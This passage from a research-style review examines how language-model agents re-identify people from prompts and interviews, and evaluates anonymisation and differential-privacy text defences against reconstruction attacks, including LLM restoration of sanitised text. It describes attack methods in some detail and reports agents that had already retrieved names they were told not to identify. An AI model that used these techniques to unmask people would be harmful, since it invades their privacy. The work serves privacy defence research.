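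A check of Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews gives a better idea of the risk to a broader group of professionals. A first pass with GPT-5.4-mini, a relatively small model, produced 124 confident results, but 60 pointed to the published dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li repeated the search for the promising cases and generally required the same person to come up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

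"Verified" here means that the agent kept arriving at the same name. Nobody knows how many of the 43 are correct, or how many people a stronger model would have found. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 47% suggests that the results for people with public web pages greatly overstate the risk to a typical professional. Even 3.4% may be too high for a typical prompt, because the interviewer asked people to talk about their work at length.

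Maria's risk could be well above the low average because her position is unusual. The prompt contains a job, a city and the word "only", and dental practices often list their clinicians online.

Most of these studies also test attacks on released datasets or public posts, where a stranger tries to identify someone from the text. A provider often already knows who the account holder is, so it doesn't need to re-identify the manager. It could also combine the prompt with others from the same account, which the attackers in these studies could not do. If an earlier conversation mentioned the company's name, finding Maria would take one search. None of these studies reports a provider doing this to its users, but the experiments show that an honest-but-curious provider would have the means.

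The 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs that a court ordered OpenAI to produce are the closest parallel to a released dataset. A colleague of Maria's who came across one of those conversations would be more like the attacker in *A False Sense of Privacy*, who already knows a few facts and wants to learn the rest.

### Defences against searching agents

Wen and Li tried several stronger defences on the same 143 interviews. In one, a language model received the list of true facts about each subject, found them in the interview and replaced them with plausible false ones. This changed fewer than 1% of the characters and cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. No configuration could identify the subject in 44 of the interviews.

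The defence failed when some passages still contained the true facts. Several models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

False details can also harm other people. If the manager changed Leeds to Sheffield, an agent might find an orthodontist of the right age there and attribute Maria's cancer to her. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?*, argue that a fall in an attacker's accuracy does not amount to privacy if the attacker becomes confident of a wrong answer, and they propose measuring confidence as well as accuracy. In their example, a post mentions a couple's first baby, which suggests that the writer is between 25 and 30. Removing the mention of the baby leaves the reader unsure of the writer's age. Replacing it with a mention of university exams would make the reader confident that the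 writer is about 21, and an advertiser or employer might act on this mistake.

Another defence uses records of the attacks. Wen and Li gave a language model the agents' search queries, results and, where available, reasoning, and had it mark the passages that exposed each person. They then fine-tuned a model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to find such passages in new interviews. Deleting those passages removed 2.6% of the characters and lowered the average success rate to 35.1%, about the same as with false details. Unlike the test with false details, this method needed no list of true facts about the person. But the strongest configurations still identified more than half of the subjects, and the researchers did not measure how useful the redacted interviews were.

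Telling the agents not to identify anyone cut average success to 21.6%, the lowest of all the defences, but one configuration, Llama 4 Maverick, identified slightly more people than before. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it. A provider could add such an instruction to its own service, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

The most promising results come from AURA, a method introduced in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026). A model with web search first lists the details that could identify the particular person, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and location. A second model repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer anything on the list. AURA then compares the result with the original to see which passages had to change, and writes several replacements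 for only those passages. It chooses the version that reveals least, or the more useful one if two are equally private.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent could already link to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. This criterion is looser than the one used for the 43 verified matches. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee's background with things the person had said, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a language model could still recover.

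| Method | Re-identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list adapted to each person | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
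| DP text rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP text rewriting, ε = 140 per token | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

The two AURA rows use different underlying models, but the adapted list also improved privacy when the model stayed the same. With GPT-4.1, it reduced GPT-5.4-mini's identifications from 14 to 6 and kept almost as much information. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA protected people about as well as the earlier rewriting method. Most of the privacy gain therefore seems to come from adapting the list to what makes each person identifiable.

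The sample is small, so seven identifications out of 53 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 25%. AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against the strongest agents from *AgentDoxx*. The usefulness score reflects what a researcher would want from an interview, not whether an assistant could answer a question about the text.

The first step can also leak details that someone wants to hide from a provider. Li and colleagues suggest that firms could run AURA's rewriting model on their own machines, but the adapted list depends on another model that reads the original text and searches the web using clues from it. In the best-performing version, that model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A firm could host this model too, but the search queries would still go to an outside company, and a query about the only orthodontist at a Leeds dental chain could reveal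 whom the manager was trying to protect.

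## Differential privacy applied to the words of a prompt

Most of the defences so far depend on judging which details could identify someone. Differential privacy (DP) is meant to avoid that judgement by adding randomness, in an amount set by a number called the privacy budget, ε. Prϵϵmpt already does this for ages and salaries. Other methods add randomness to every word of a prompt, or even every letter.

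### What the guarantee covers

DP began in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about groups of people. Suppose a health service publishes the number of orthodontists in Leeds who are on sick leave. Someone who knows about all of them except Maria could work out whether she is on leave by subtraction. If the service adds a small random number to the total first, the subtraction becomes unreliable. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S:

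Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together. When ε is 0.1, adding Maria's record can make any result at most 11% more likely. A looser variant, (ε, δ)-DP, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows the limit to fail occasionally.

The health service in this example still holds the true records, as a provider would hold a true prompt. In local DP, each user adds the randomness before sending anything. The inequality must then hold for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y:

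Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

This limits how far an observer's beliefs can shift. Seeing y can multiply the observer's prior odds of x over x′ by at most e^ε. Suppose a provider thinks it equally likely that Maria is starting chemotherapy or a language course, and the manager sends one randomised word. The provider can then become at most 73% sure that it is chemotherapy at an ε of 1, and at most 98% sure at an ε of 4. If an earlier conversation had already made the provider 95% sure, DP would not undo that. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, therefore describe the guarantee as relative, not as absolute secrecy.

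The oldest local method is randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and gives a random yes or no on tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes three times in four, and the others say it once in four, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. One answer reveals little, but if 40% of 10,000 people say yes, the researcher can estimate that the true share is 30%, because the random answers largely cancel out.

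Noise added to a single prompt can't be averaged out across many people's answers. The assistant has to act on this manager's words, so noise that hides them from the provider also hides them from the assistant.

### Randomised response with 20 words

To apply the technique to a word, the manager's software can start with a list of, say, 20 candidates that includes the true word. It keeps the true word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 19) and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. The probability of keeping the true word is 74% at an ε of 4 and 12.5% at an ε of 1, compared with 5% if the software picked from all 20 at random.

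At an ε of 4, about 22 of the 30 words in the manager's prompt would be left unchanged, and the provider could probably reconstruct much of the rest. At an ε of 1, about four would be left unchanged, too few for any assistant to write the letter.

A real vocabulary makes this worse. With 80,000 candidates and an ε of 4, fewer than one word in 1,000 would stay unchanged, and keeping 74% of words unchanged would need an ε of more than 12. Designers can get around this by shortening the list of candidates, or by giving a word less protection against being told apart from words of very different meaning.

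The second approach is metric DP, which *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) calls the predominant notion for word-level methods. It comes from location privacy, where a phone might report a point near its true position so that a weather app still works. The inequality becomes:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here, d is the distance between two words, usually measured between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Suppose "chemotherapy" is 2 units from "radiotherapy" and 8 units from "holiday". At an ε of 1, an output can be up to about 7 times as likely if the original word was "chemotherapy" as if it was "radiotherapy", and up to about 3,000 times as likely as if it was "holiday". The provider can therefore tell that the word was not "holiday", even if it cannot tell which treatment the manager mentioned.

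### Replacing one word at a time

The best-known word-level method comes from Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. For each word, the software does the following:

1. It looks up the word's embedding, which is a point in a space with, say, 300 dimensions.
2. It draws a random direction and a random distance. The average distance is the number of dimensions divided by ε.
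3. It moves the point that far in that direction.
4. It finds the vocabulary word nearest to the new point and puts it in the text.

At an ε of 23, the average move is 13 units in 300 dimensions but only about 2 in 50 dimensions. The same ε can therefore mean very different amounts of noise, and it isn't comparable with an ε from ordinary DP. Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim DP's traditional guarantee.

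They suggest choosing ε by experiment instead. They ran each word through the software 1,000 times and counted how often it came back unchanged and how many different replacements it produced. With 50-dimensional embeddings and an ε of 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different results.

Their method suits tasks in which single words matter little. Software trained on altered film reviews to tell praise from criticism lost less than 2% of its accuracy. Performance dropped further on Enron emails and was most sensitive to noise on questions about insurance, which averaged seven words each. The researchers also assumed that a trusted company would collect one word from each user and pass the altered words to an analyst, which is a different use from protecting a chat prompt.

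*Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) introduces SanText, which draws a replacement y for each word x directly from the vocabulary, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2), so closer words are more likely. The earlier method adds noise to the word's vector, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the result is often far from any sensible word. At the same ε, SanText raised accuracy on a sentiment test by 28% on average compared with the earlier method, and ran about 60 times as fast.

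*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, which shortens the list of possible replacements. CusText picks a word, groups it with its nearest neighbours, removes the group from the vocabulary and repeats until every word has a group. Groups contain 20 words by default. Each word can be replaced only by a member of its own group, and closer members are again more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that the older methods needed this change because they reached reasonable accuracy only at an ε above 10. At an ε of 2, the older methods were around 50% accurate on two-way classification, no better than chance.

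The short list weakens the guarantee, which limits only how well the provider can tell apart words in the same group. If the group for "chemotherapy" consists of 20 medical treatments, the provider learns for certain that the manager mentioned a treatment, however small ε is.

### Paraphrasing with noise

A word-by-word method cannot change a sentence's word order. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) proposed having a language model paraphrase the whole text, with randomness in its choice of words. A later method, DP-Prompt, does this by instructing an existing model to paraphrase. For a prompt, the paraphrasing model has to run on the user's side, since its input is the original text.

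Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, outline the steps. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the paraphrase. The software clips the scores to a fixed range, so that no word can be too far ahead of the others. It then divides them by a temperature T, converts them into probabilities and draws a word. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The software adds the word to the paraphrase and repeats the process for the next one. If Δ is the width of the allowed range, each word costs:

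ε = 2Δ/T

With a score range of 10 and a temperature of 2, each word uses a privacy budget of 10. That sounds like weak protection, but it still ruins the text. Even if the right word has the highest possible score and 50,000 others have the lowest, the software picks the right word only 0.3% of the time. This explains why DP rewriting kept none of the information at that budget in the tests of AURA.

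### Scrambling the letters

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised response to single characters. The software keeps each printable character other than the space, of which there are 94, with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. It sends the scrambled text to the hosted assistant, which repairs what it can and then carries out the task.

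The method relies on common words being easier to recover than rare ones. A model can usually guess a damaged common word from its length, its surviving letters and the rest of the sentence, but these clues reveal much less about an unusual surname or a phone number. The software therefore does not need to detect identifiers, and it scrambles those that a filter would miss.

The table shows the results for medical records that GPT-4o mini restored. The sensitive words are names, locations, contact details and record numbers. The shares of characters kept follow from the formula.

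| ε per character | Characters kept | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 5 | 61% | 6% | 43% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 18% | 70% |
| 6 | 81% | 34% | 83% |
| 7 | 92% | 74% | 92% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend an ε of 5.5 with this model. At that setting, a summary of the scrambled record scored about 80% for similarity to a summary of the original. In their comparison, the method generally kept summaries closer to the original than Feyisetan and colleagues' word-level method did at similar levels of protection. Presidio also produced useful summaries, but it has only one setting.

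This method would protect Maria's surname fairly well. All eight letters of "Kowalska" would survive together only 8% of the time, although a provider with a list of the clinic's staff could match a damaged version to her name. But the method depends on the assistant being able to restore ordinary words such as "chemotherapy", "only" and "orthodontist". "52" would come through intact about half the time. The provider would probably end up with much the same description of Maria as an ordinary filter leaves.

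The restoration rates also depend on the model used to restore the text. GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the assistants available in late 2026, and a provider could use its best model. The researchers suggest choosing ε by testing against a strong model.

### Repairing the answer on the user's side

An assistant that receives altered words will answer the altered request. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept this in *InferDPT* and use a small model on the user's own machine to correct the answer.

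The user's software splits the prompt into an instruction, which it sends unchanged, and a document, in which it replaces every token. In the paper's example, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" becomes "Lin living at city Barcelona" at an ε of 2 and "Ben lives at urban Boston" at an ε of 10. The hosted model continues the altered text. The local model then receives the original document and the hosted model's reply, and uses whatever fits from the reply to write a version that matches the original.

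The manager's altered prompt might describe a hospital in Bradford whose surgeon begins physiotherapy in April. The hosted assistant would write a letter to that surgeon, and the local model would reuse its structure and phrasing in the letter to Maria. This can work because a good letter about reduced hours is similar whoever receives it. However, the manager's instruction to draft a letter agreeing her reduced hours would reach the provider unchanged.

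InferDPT can choose replacement tokens with SanText or CusText, but it also introduces its own method, RanText. RanText adds noise to a token's embedding and measures how far the embedding has moved. Every token within that distance of the original becomes a candidate, and closer candidates are more likely to be chosen. Tong and colleagues prove the DP inequality for tokens that share a candidate list. But RanText builds the list around the true token, so a different true token would have produced a different list. The proof therefore covers less than local DP, which requires the inequality to hold between any two inputs.

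In the test, the system continued the first 50 tokens of an article. The scores below compare the continuations with human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, with RanText at an ε of 3. The local model was a 3.9-gigabyte version of Vicuna.

| Type of article | GPT-4 with the original text | Local model alone | InferDPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
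| Research papers | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

InferDPT kept most of GPT-4's advantage over the local model on news but almost none on research papers, where the local model alone would have done about as well. Tong and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to GPT-4's, which fits the news result much better than the other two. Many continuations of a news story are acceptable, but a question about a particular contract or drug usually has a right answer, which an altered prompt may not produce.

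CusText scored 0.46 on research papers, better than RanText. The researchers attribute this partly to CusText leaving proper nouns unaltered, while RanText discards any token outside its vocabulary. If "Kowalska" is not in a method's vocabulary, the method has to either keep the name or discard it. Keeping it exposes Maria, and the differential privacy guarantee no longer holds.

### Adding up the budget

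An ε of 4 in these methods applies to one word. When software releases several randomised results about the same text, their privacy budgets add up. Mattern and colleagues show this for a text of n words. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities for each word. Each word's probability can change by a factor of up to e^ε, so the product can change by a factor of up to e^(nε).

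The manager's 30 words, at an ε of 4 each, give a total ε of 120, and e^120 is about 10^52. Within that limit, an observer could go from thinking a particular prompt almost impossible to being almost certain of it. To reduce the total to 1, the manager would need an ε of 1/30 per word. With 20 candidates, each true word would then be kept 5.2% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The character-level method, at its recommended setting, gives a total ε of 792 for the prompt's 144 characters.

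Tong and colleagues instead conclude that no risk accumulates, because each token goes through the random step only once and its budget stays at ε. This is correct for a single token. If two prompts differ only in whether Maria is starting "chemotherapy" or "training", the limit at an ε of 4 is e^4, or about 55. But describing a person takes several words. Replacing Maria with another employee would change four words (first name, surname, age and job), which raises the total ε to 16 and the limit to e^16, or about 9 million.

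Even the limit for one word assumes that the observer learns nothing about that word from the others. Batan Arachchige and colleagues give the example of ten relatives who live together and are either all susceptible to a disease or all safe from it. Each gives a randomised answer, but the ten answers together reveal whether the relatives are susceptible. The words of a sentence depend on each other in a similar way. If a prompt contains a date and a request for reduced hours, some words are much more likely than others to appear between them.

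Repetition also adds to the total privacy loss. If a long document mentions chemotherapy ten times and the software replaces each mention separately, the provider gets ten chances to guess the word. A chat app resends earlier turns with each new message, so randomising them afresh each time would add to the loss again. To avoid this, the software would need to save the first altered version and reuse it.

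Metric DP makes this growth harder to notice because its limit loosens as the distance between two texts grows, while the published ε stays the same. The usual distance is the sum of the distances between the texts' words, so longer texts tend to be further apart. Mattern and colleagues give the example of one person who writes "Today I feel great" and another who writes "I feel great today". If both add that they will get a coffee, the distance between their texts will probably grow, although their styles differ no more than before.

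### Which unit to protect

Every DP guarantee must specify a unit, the thing that may differ between the two inputs being compared. In a patient database, the obvious unit is one patient's record. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that language has no such obvious unit. They were writing about training data, but prompts raise the same difficulty.

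If the unit is a word or a sentence, the guarantee might hide a password, but most secrets extend over more text. The unit can instead be everything one user has written, but then the guarantee does not cover what other people write about that user. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves the secret in Bob's. They also found an email in the Enron collection in which an employee passed on his wife's social security number. Maria is in the wife's position, because all the text about her belongs to someone else's account.

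A larger unit of privacy can cover secrets that several people share, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. For information that appears in the data of k people, the privacy budget becomes kε. Brown and colleagues object that widely shared information can still be highly sensitive. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers for a year before publishing them.

Applying local DP to the whole prompt with a small ε would require any two prompts to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. The provider would then receive much the same text whether the manager had asked for a letter to Maria or a recipe for soup, and could not usefully answer either request.

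*Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) proposes a compromise for companies that collect statistics. An observer might learn that someone sends hundreds of messages a day, but would struggle to tell whether that person ever uses a particular word. This works for counting popular words, because the company does not need to know what any one message means.

According to Brown and colleagues, the unit of protection would ideally be the secret itself, such as Alice's divorce. But the software would first have to recognise every passage that reveals the divorce, and DP was attractive largely because it did not require that.

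### Length, grammar and writing style

Word-by-word replacement preserves the number of words, so a provider that receives a 30-word output can rule out every prompt of another length. Strictly, this breaks the DP inequality, which does not allow an output to be possible for one input and impossible for another. Mattern and colleagues note that designers avoid this by limiting the guarantee to texts of equal length. The character-level method also preserves the length of each word, so the provider would learn that Maria's surname has eight letters.

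The replacements damage grammar too, because the software chooses each one independently of the rest of the sentence. Mattern and colleagues tested the method of Feyisetan and colleagues on 1,000 words. It changed the part of speech, for example from noun to adjective, for 17.3% of words at an ε of 8 and 7.8% at an ε of 10.

They also tested whether the altered text still revealed its author, using software trained to identify the writer of a review from 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific writers. One attacker trained the software on the original reviews, while another, who knew which method the writers were using, trained it on reviews altered the same way. The last column shows how well similar software, also trained on altered reviews, could tell whether a review was positive. A score of 0 means guessing, and 1 is perfect.

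| Version of the reviews | Author identified, attacker trained on originals | Author identified, attacker trained on altered text | Opinion identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Word replacement, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Word replacement, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 10 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Word replacement at an ε of 10 looks effective against the first attacker but does almost nothing against the second. Any provider could use the second attacker's methods, because they are public. The risk matters most when the prompt arrives through another firm's software, because otherwise the provider already knows who the account holder is.

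Paraphrasing gave a better balance, but the DP guarantee probably contributed little. The results barely changed between the last two rows, although the budget differed a hundredfold. The paraphrases were also fluent at an ε of 0.1, where the stated limits would make every word in the vocabulary almost equally likely and the output gibberish. The tested software presumably did not keep its scores within those limits. If so, the experiment is evidence that paraphrasing works as a disguise, but the ε is unproven.

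### Replacements that keep the topic

Replacing a word with one close in meaning keeps the text useful but can also reveal its subject. When Feyisetan and colleagues used settings at which an average word came back unchanged 100 times in 1,000, "hockey" turned into words such as "football" and "lacrosse". With less noise, it became "goaltender". A reader who saw any of these replacements would know the writer was discussing sport.

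If the software changed "chemotherapy" to "radiotherapy", the provider would still learn that Maria has cancer. The manager would gain very little privacy and might get back a letter naming the wrong treatment. InferDPT's local model could correct the letter, but the provider would already have the altered prompt.

Word-level replacement leaves some words unchanged. Pang and colleagues show a short text in which a man introduces himself and mentions his home town. After replacement at an ε of 8, the text contains the phrase "i'm tony has i live in taichung, taiwan", which is ungrammatical but still includes his name and town. DP-Prompt's paraphrase of the same text also kept the town.

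Unusual words with no close neighbours are especially likely to stay unchanged, because a noisy point may still be nearer to the original word than to any other. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) warns of a severe privacy breach when sensitive words stay unchanged. It proposes noise of a different shape and reports significantly better privacy statistics with no loss of usefulness.

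### Spending the budget on sensitive words

Defenders of word-level DP reply that protecting "the" as strongly as "chemotherapy" wastes most of the privacy budget. SanText+, an extension of SanText, treats the rarer words in a collection of texts as sensitive and always draws a replacement for them, but leaves each common word unchanged with a fixed probability. CusText+ skips very common words such as "a" and "of". *A Different Level Text Protection Mechanism With Differential Privacy* (2024) builds on CusText and varies the noise with each word's importance, measured by the weight that the language model BERT gives the word in its sentence.

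This makes the text more readable. If the manager's software changed only six words, each at an ε of 4, their budgets would add up to 24, and most of the sentence would keep its grammar. But that total covers only those six words, and the provider would read the other 24 words exactly as the manager typed them. The result also depends on choosing the right six. Rarity is a reasonable clue for "Kowalska" and "orthodontist", but it would probably miss "only", which helps a lot to identify Maria. A word's importance to BERT doesn't measure the harm it could do her. The software still has to judge which details are sensitive, as an ordinary filter does.

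Altered text stays most useful for tasks that need much less detail than a letter does. Yue and colleagues trained a model on altered text and tested how often an attacker could use it to guess a hidden word. SanText improved the defence rate by 20% and reduced usefulness by 4% on the sentiment test. A company that wants to know whether thousands of reviews are favourable could accept that trade-off.

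Another reply is that e^120 is a worst case. Brown and colleagues accept that real leakage is often smaller than DP's proven limits allow, so a method with a total budget of 120 might protect people reasonably well in practice. But its users would be relying on tests against particular attackers, as users of ordinary sanitisation do, and a stronger attacker could learn more than those tests showed.

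## Recovering the original from differentially private text

Researchers test DP text rewriting with reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the original words from the altered ones. Designers publish their methods, so the attacker in these tests knows how likely the software is to turn any word into any other. The attacker can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible original word is, given the altered one.

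### Guessing from one altered word

Suppose the manager's software protects only the word for what Maria starts on 3 March. It uses randomised response with an ε of 1 and three candidates, "training", "chemotherapy" and "university", so it keeps the true word 58% of the time and replaces it with each of the others 21% of the time. From other staff letters, the provider thinks there is an 80% chance that the true word is "training" and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The provider then receives a prompt containing "chemotherapy".

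For each candidate, the provider multiplies the prior probability by the chance that the candidate would have produced "chemotherapy". It then divides each product by the sum of all three to get that candidate's updated probability.

| Possible original | Prior belief | Chance of producing "chemotherapy" | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 21% | 0.170 | 68% |
| Chemotherapy | 10% | 58% | 0.058 | 23% |
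| University | 10% | 21% | 0.021 | 9% |

The provider's best guess is still "training", and in cases like this one it is right 68% of the time. That success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the provider would have made the same guess without seeing the altered word, which lowered its confidence from 80% to 68%.

If the software had produced "training" instead, the provider's belief that the original word was "training" would have risen to 92%. The provider's best guess is "training" whichever word it receives, so over many prompts it is right 80% of the time. Someone who never saw the text would do equally well from prior knowledge, so none of that success comes from leakage.

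Differential privacy limits only what the output adds to an attacker's existing beliefs, so the attacker may still recover text by guessing from prior knowledge. Its defenders' main reply to reconstruction studies is therefore that a high success rate may show only that language is predictable.

The reply is convincing at an ε of 1 but much less so at 4. When the provider receives Maria's true word, "chemotherapy", its belief that this is the original rises from 10% to 23% at an ε of 1, but to 86% at an ε of 4. At the higher setting, the provider's best guess is always the word it receives, and its overall success rises from 80% to 96%, a gain of 16 percentage points that is due to leakage.

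### Adding the context

Some of the researchers behind InferDPT later turned this reasoning into a general attack. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, write x for a possible original word and y for the altered word. The attacker chooses the x that maximises:

Pr(x | y) = Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) / Pr(y)

Pr(x) is how common the word x is in the original texts, and Pr(y | x) comes from the published method. Pr(y) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. No strategy based on the altered word alone can do better, because an attacker who sometimes picks a less probable candidate will be right less often.

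The rest of the altered sentence, c, provides further evidence. The attacker now maximises:

Pr(x | y, c) = [Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) / Pr(y)] × [Pr(c | x, y) / Pr(c | y)]

The new term Pr(c | x, y) is the probability of seeing those surrounding words if x was the original. Suppose the words around "chemotherapy" in the altered prompt still suggest illness and are ten times as likely to appear if Maria is starting chemotherapy as if she is starting training or university. The probability the provider assigns to "chemotherapy" then rises from 23% to 75%, even though ε for that word is still 1.

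An attacker rarely knows these probabilities exactly. Tong and colleagues therefore assume the attacker has a "shadow dataset" of similar texts and can count how often each word appears in it. They add a small constant to each count so that words missing from the dataset are not ruled out. To take context into account, they fine-tune BERT, an old and fairly small language model, to predict whether a candidate fits the altered sentence. Running BERT on every candidate would be slow, so they run it only on the ten that the simpler formula ranks highest.

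A provider with years of stored conversations would have a far better shadow dataset than most attackers.

### Half the words at an ε of 4

Tong and colleagues attacked SanText+ and CusText+, which randomly replace sensitive words with others of similar meaning. They tested the attacks on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), news articles, question-paragraph pairs and Yelp reviews. The methods altered 20,000 private sentences from each collection, and the attacker had 1,000 other sentences from the same source.

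The paper compared seven attacks. Three were older methods: choosing the word with the nearest embedding, training a model to reverse the replacements, and hiding the altered word and predicting the original from its neighbours. Two were the new attacks, with and without context. The last two were idealised versions of the new attacks that used the true word frequencies, as a benchmark for how much an attacker could recover.

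The most widely quoted result is a 46.4% relative improvement over the best earlier attack, on film reviews that CusText+ had altered at an ε of 4. The new attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words, which implies that the earlier one recovered about 34%, or 16 percentage points fewer. If the gain were 46.4 percentage points, the earlier attack would have recovered only 4%, less than the 5% expected from guessing at random among CusText+'s 20 candidates.

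Context contributed only a small part of this. The attack recovered 47.0% of the words when it considered only the top-ranked candidate, which left BERT nothing to choose between. The idealised version reached 52.5%, but it also relied on BERT, so an attacker with a stronger language model might exceed that figure by making better use of the context. Tong and colleagues say they have not found a way to calculate the exact limit.

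Against SanText+, small changes in ε made a large difference. The table shows the share of sensitive words that the attack without context recovered.

| Type of text | ε = 2 | ε = 2.8 | ε = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 18% | 65% | 84% |
| Questions and paragraphs | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| News | 22% | 71% | 89% |

A user who raised ε from 2 to 3.2 to make the text more readable would lose most of the protection. The attack is also simple at high values of ε, because the software often leaves the original word in place, so the best guess is usually the word in the altered text.

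The new attacks worked best when the attacker had text similar to the text under attack. When Tong and colleagues used film reviews as the shadow dataset for an attack on questions and paragraphs, the new attacks did only about as well as the older methods.

### Separating leakage from good guessing

These percentages do not show how many words the attacker could have guessed without the altered text. The older attack that hides the altered word gives a rough estimate, although it still uses the other altered words. On the questions and paragraphs at an ε of 3.2, it recovered less than half as many words as most of the other attacks. The altered words therefore revealed a good deal about the originals at that setting, and the defenders' reply cannot account for most of the result.

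A more direct approach is to subtract the score of a trivial guess. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), which tests attacks on models split between two computers, found that such a guess scored 2.6% on Wikipedia text and 20.3% on code. An attack that recovered 25% of the tokens would therefore beat the guess by 22.4 percentage points on Wikipedia text but by only 4.7 on code.

For their letter-scrambling method, Batan Arachchige and colleagues calculated how often a word of random characters would be recovered correctly, which depends only on its length and ε. Language models restored names, addresses and other sensitive words about as often as this calculation predicted. This supports the defenders' argument about unusual names. It is less reassuring for words such as "orthodontist", which can identify Maria but which the researchers did not count as sensitive.

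### Asking a chat model to restore the text

Pang and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They showed a language model an example of an original text and its altered version, told the model it might have seen the original, and asked it to restore another text. The attack requires no training or knowledge of probabilities, so anyone with access to a capable model could try it.

The attack was tested on 284 short Wikipedia passages altered with Feyisetan and colleagues' word-level method. At an ε of 12, it succeeded on 94% of passages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% with GPT-4o, both models from 2024. An attack counted as successful if it recovered a single detail, so these figures don't show how often it recovered a whole passage.

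To score an attack, the researchers used software to mark the names, places, dates, numbers and similar details in each passage. They ignored any detail that had survived the alteration, since the attacker could already read it. An attack on a passage counted as successful if at least one of the remaining details appeared in the restored text. The table gives the success rate and the recall, which is the average share of the missing details that the model recovered.

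| Model | ε = 12: at least one detail | ε = 12: recall | ε = 8: at least one detail | ε = 8: recall | ε = 4: at least one detail | ε = 4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 72% | 23% | 44% | 8% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 32% | 60% | 12% | 6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 45% | 68% | 18% | 6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 65% | 17% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 57% | 79% | 29% | 12% | 1.5% |
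| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 56% | 77% | 27% | 9% | 1.0% |

The two best models recovered a little over half of the missing details at an ε of 12 and almost none at 4. They also made many mistakes. Only about 55% of the details Claude 3.5 Sonnet added at an ε of 12 were in the original passage, and at 8 only 30% were. A provider that used this attack on a private prompt would struggle to tell the recovered facts from the invented ones.

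The attack scored lower against DP-Prompt, which paraphrases the whole text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one missing detail in about 30% of those passages. The paraphrases had kept most of the names and dates, which left less to recover, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that DP-Prompt protects privacy better.

### Did the models remember the passages?

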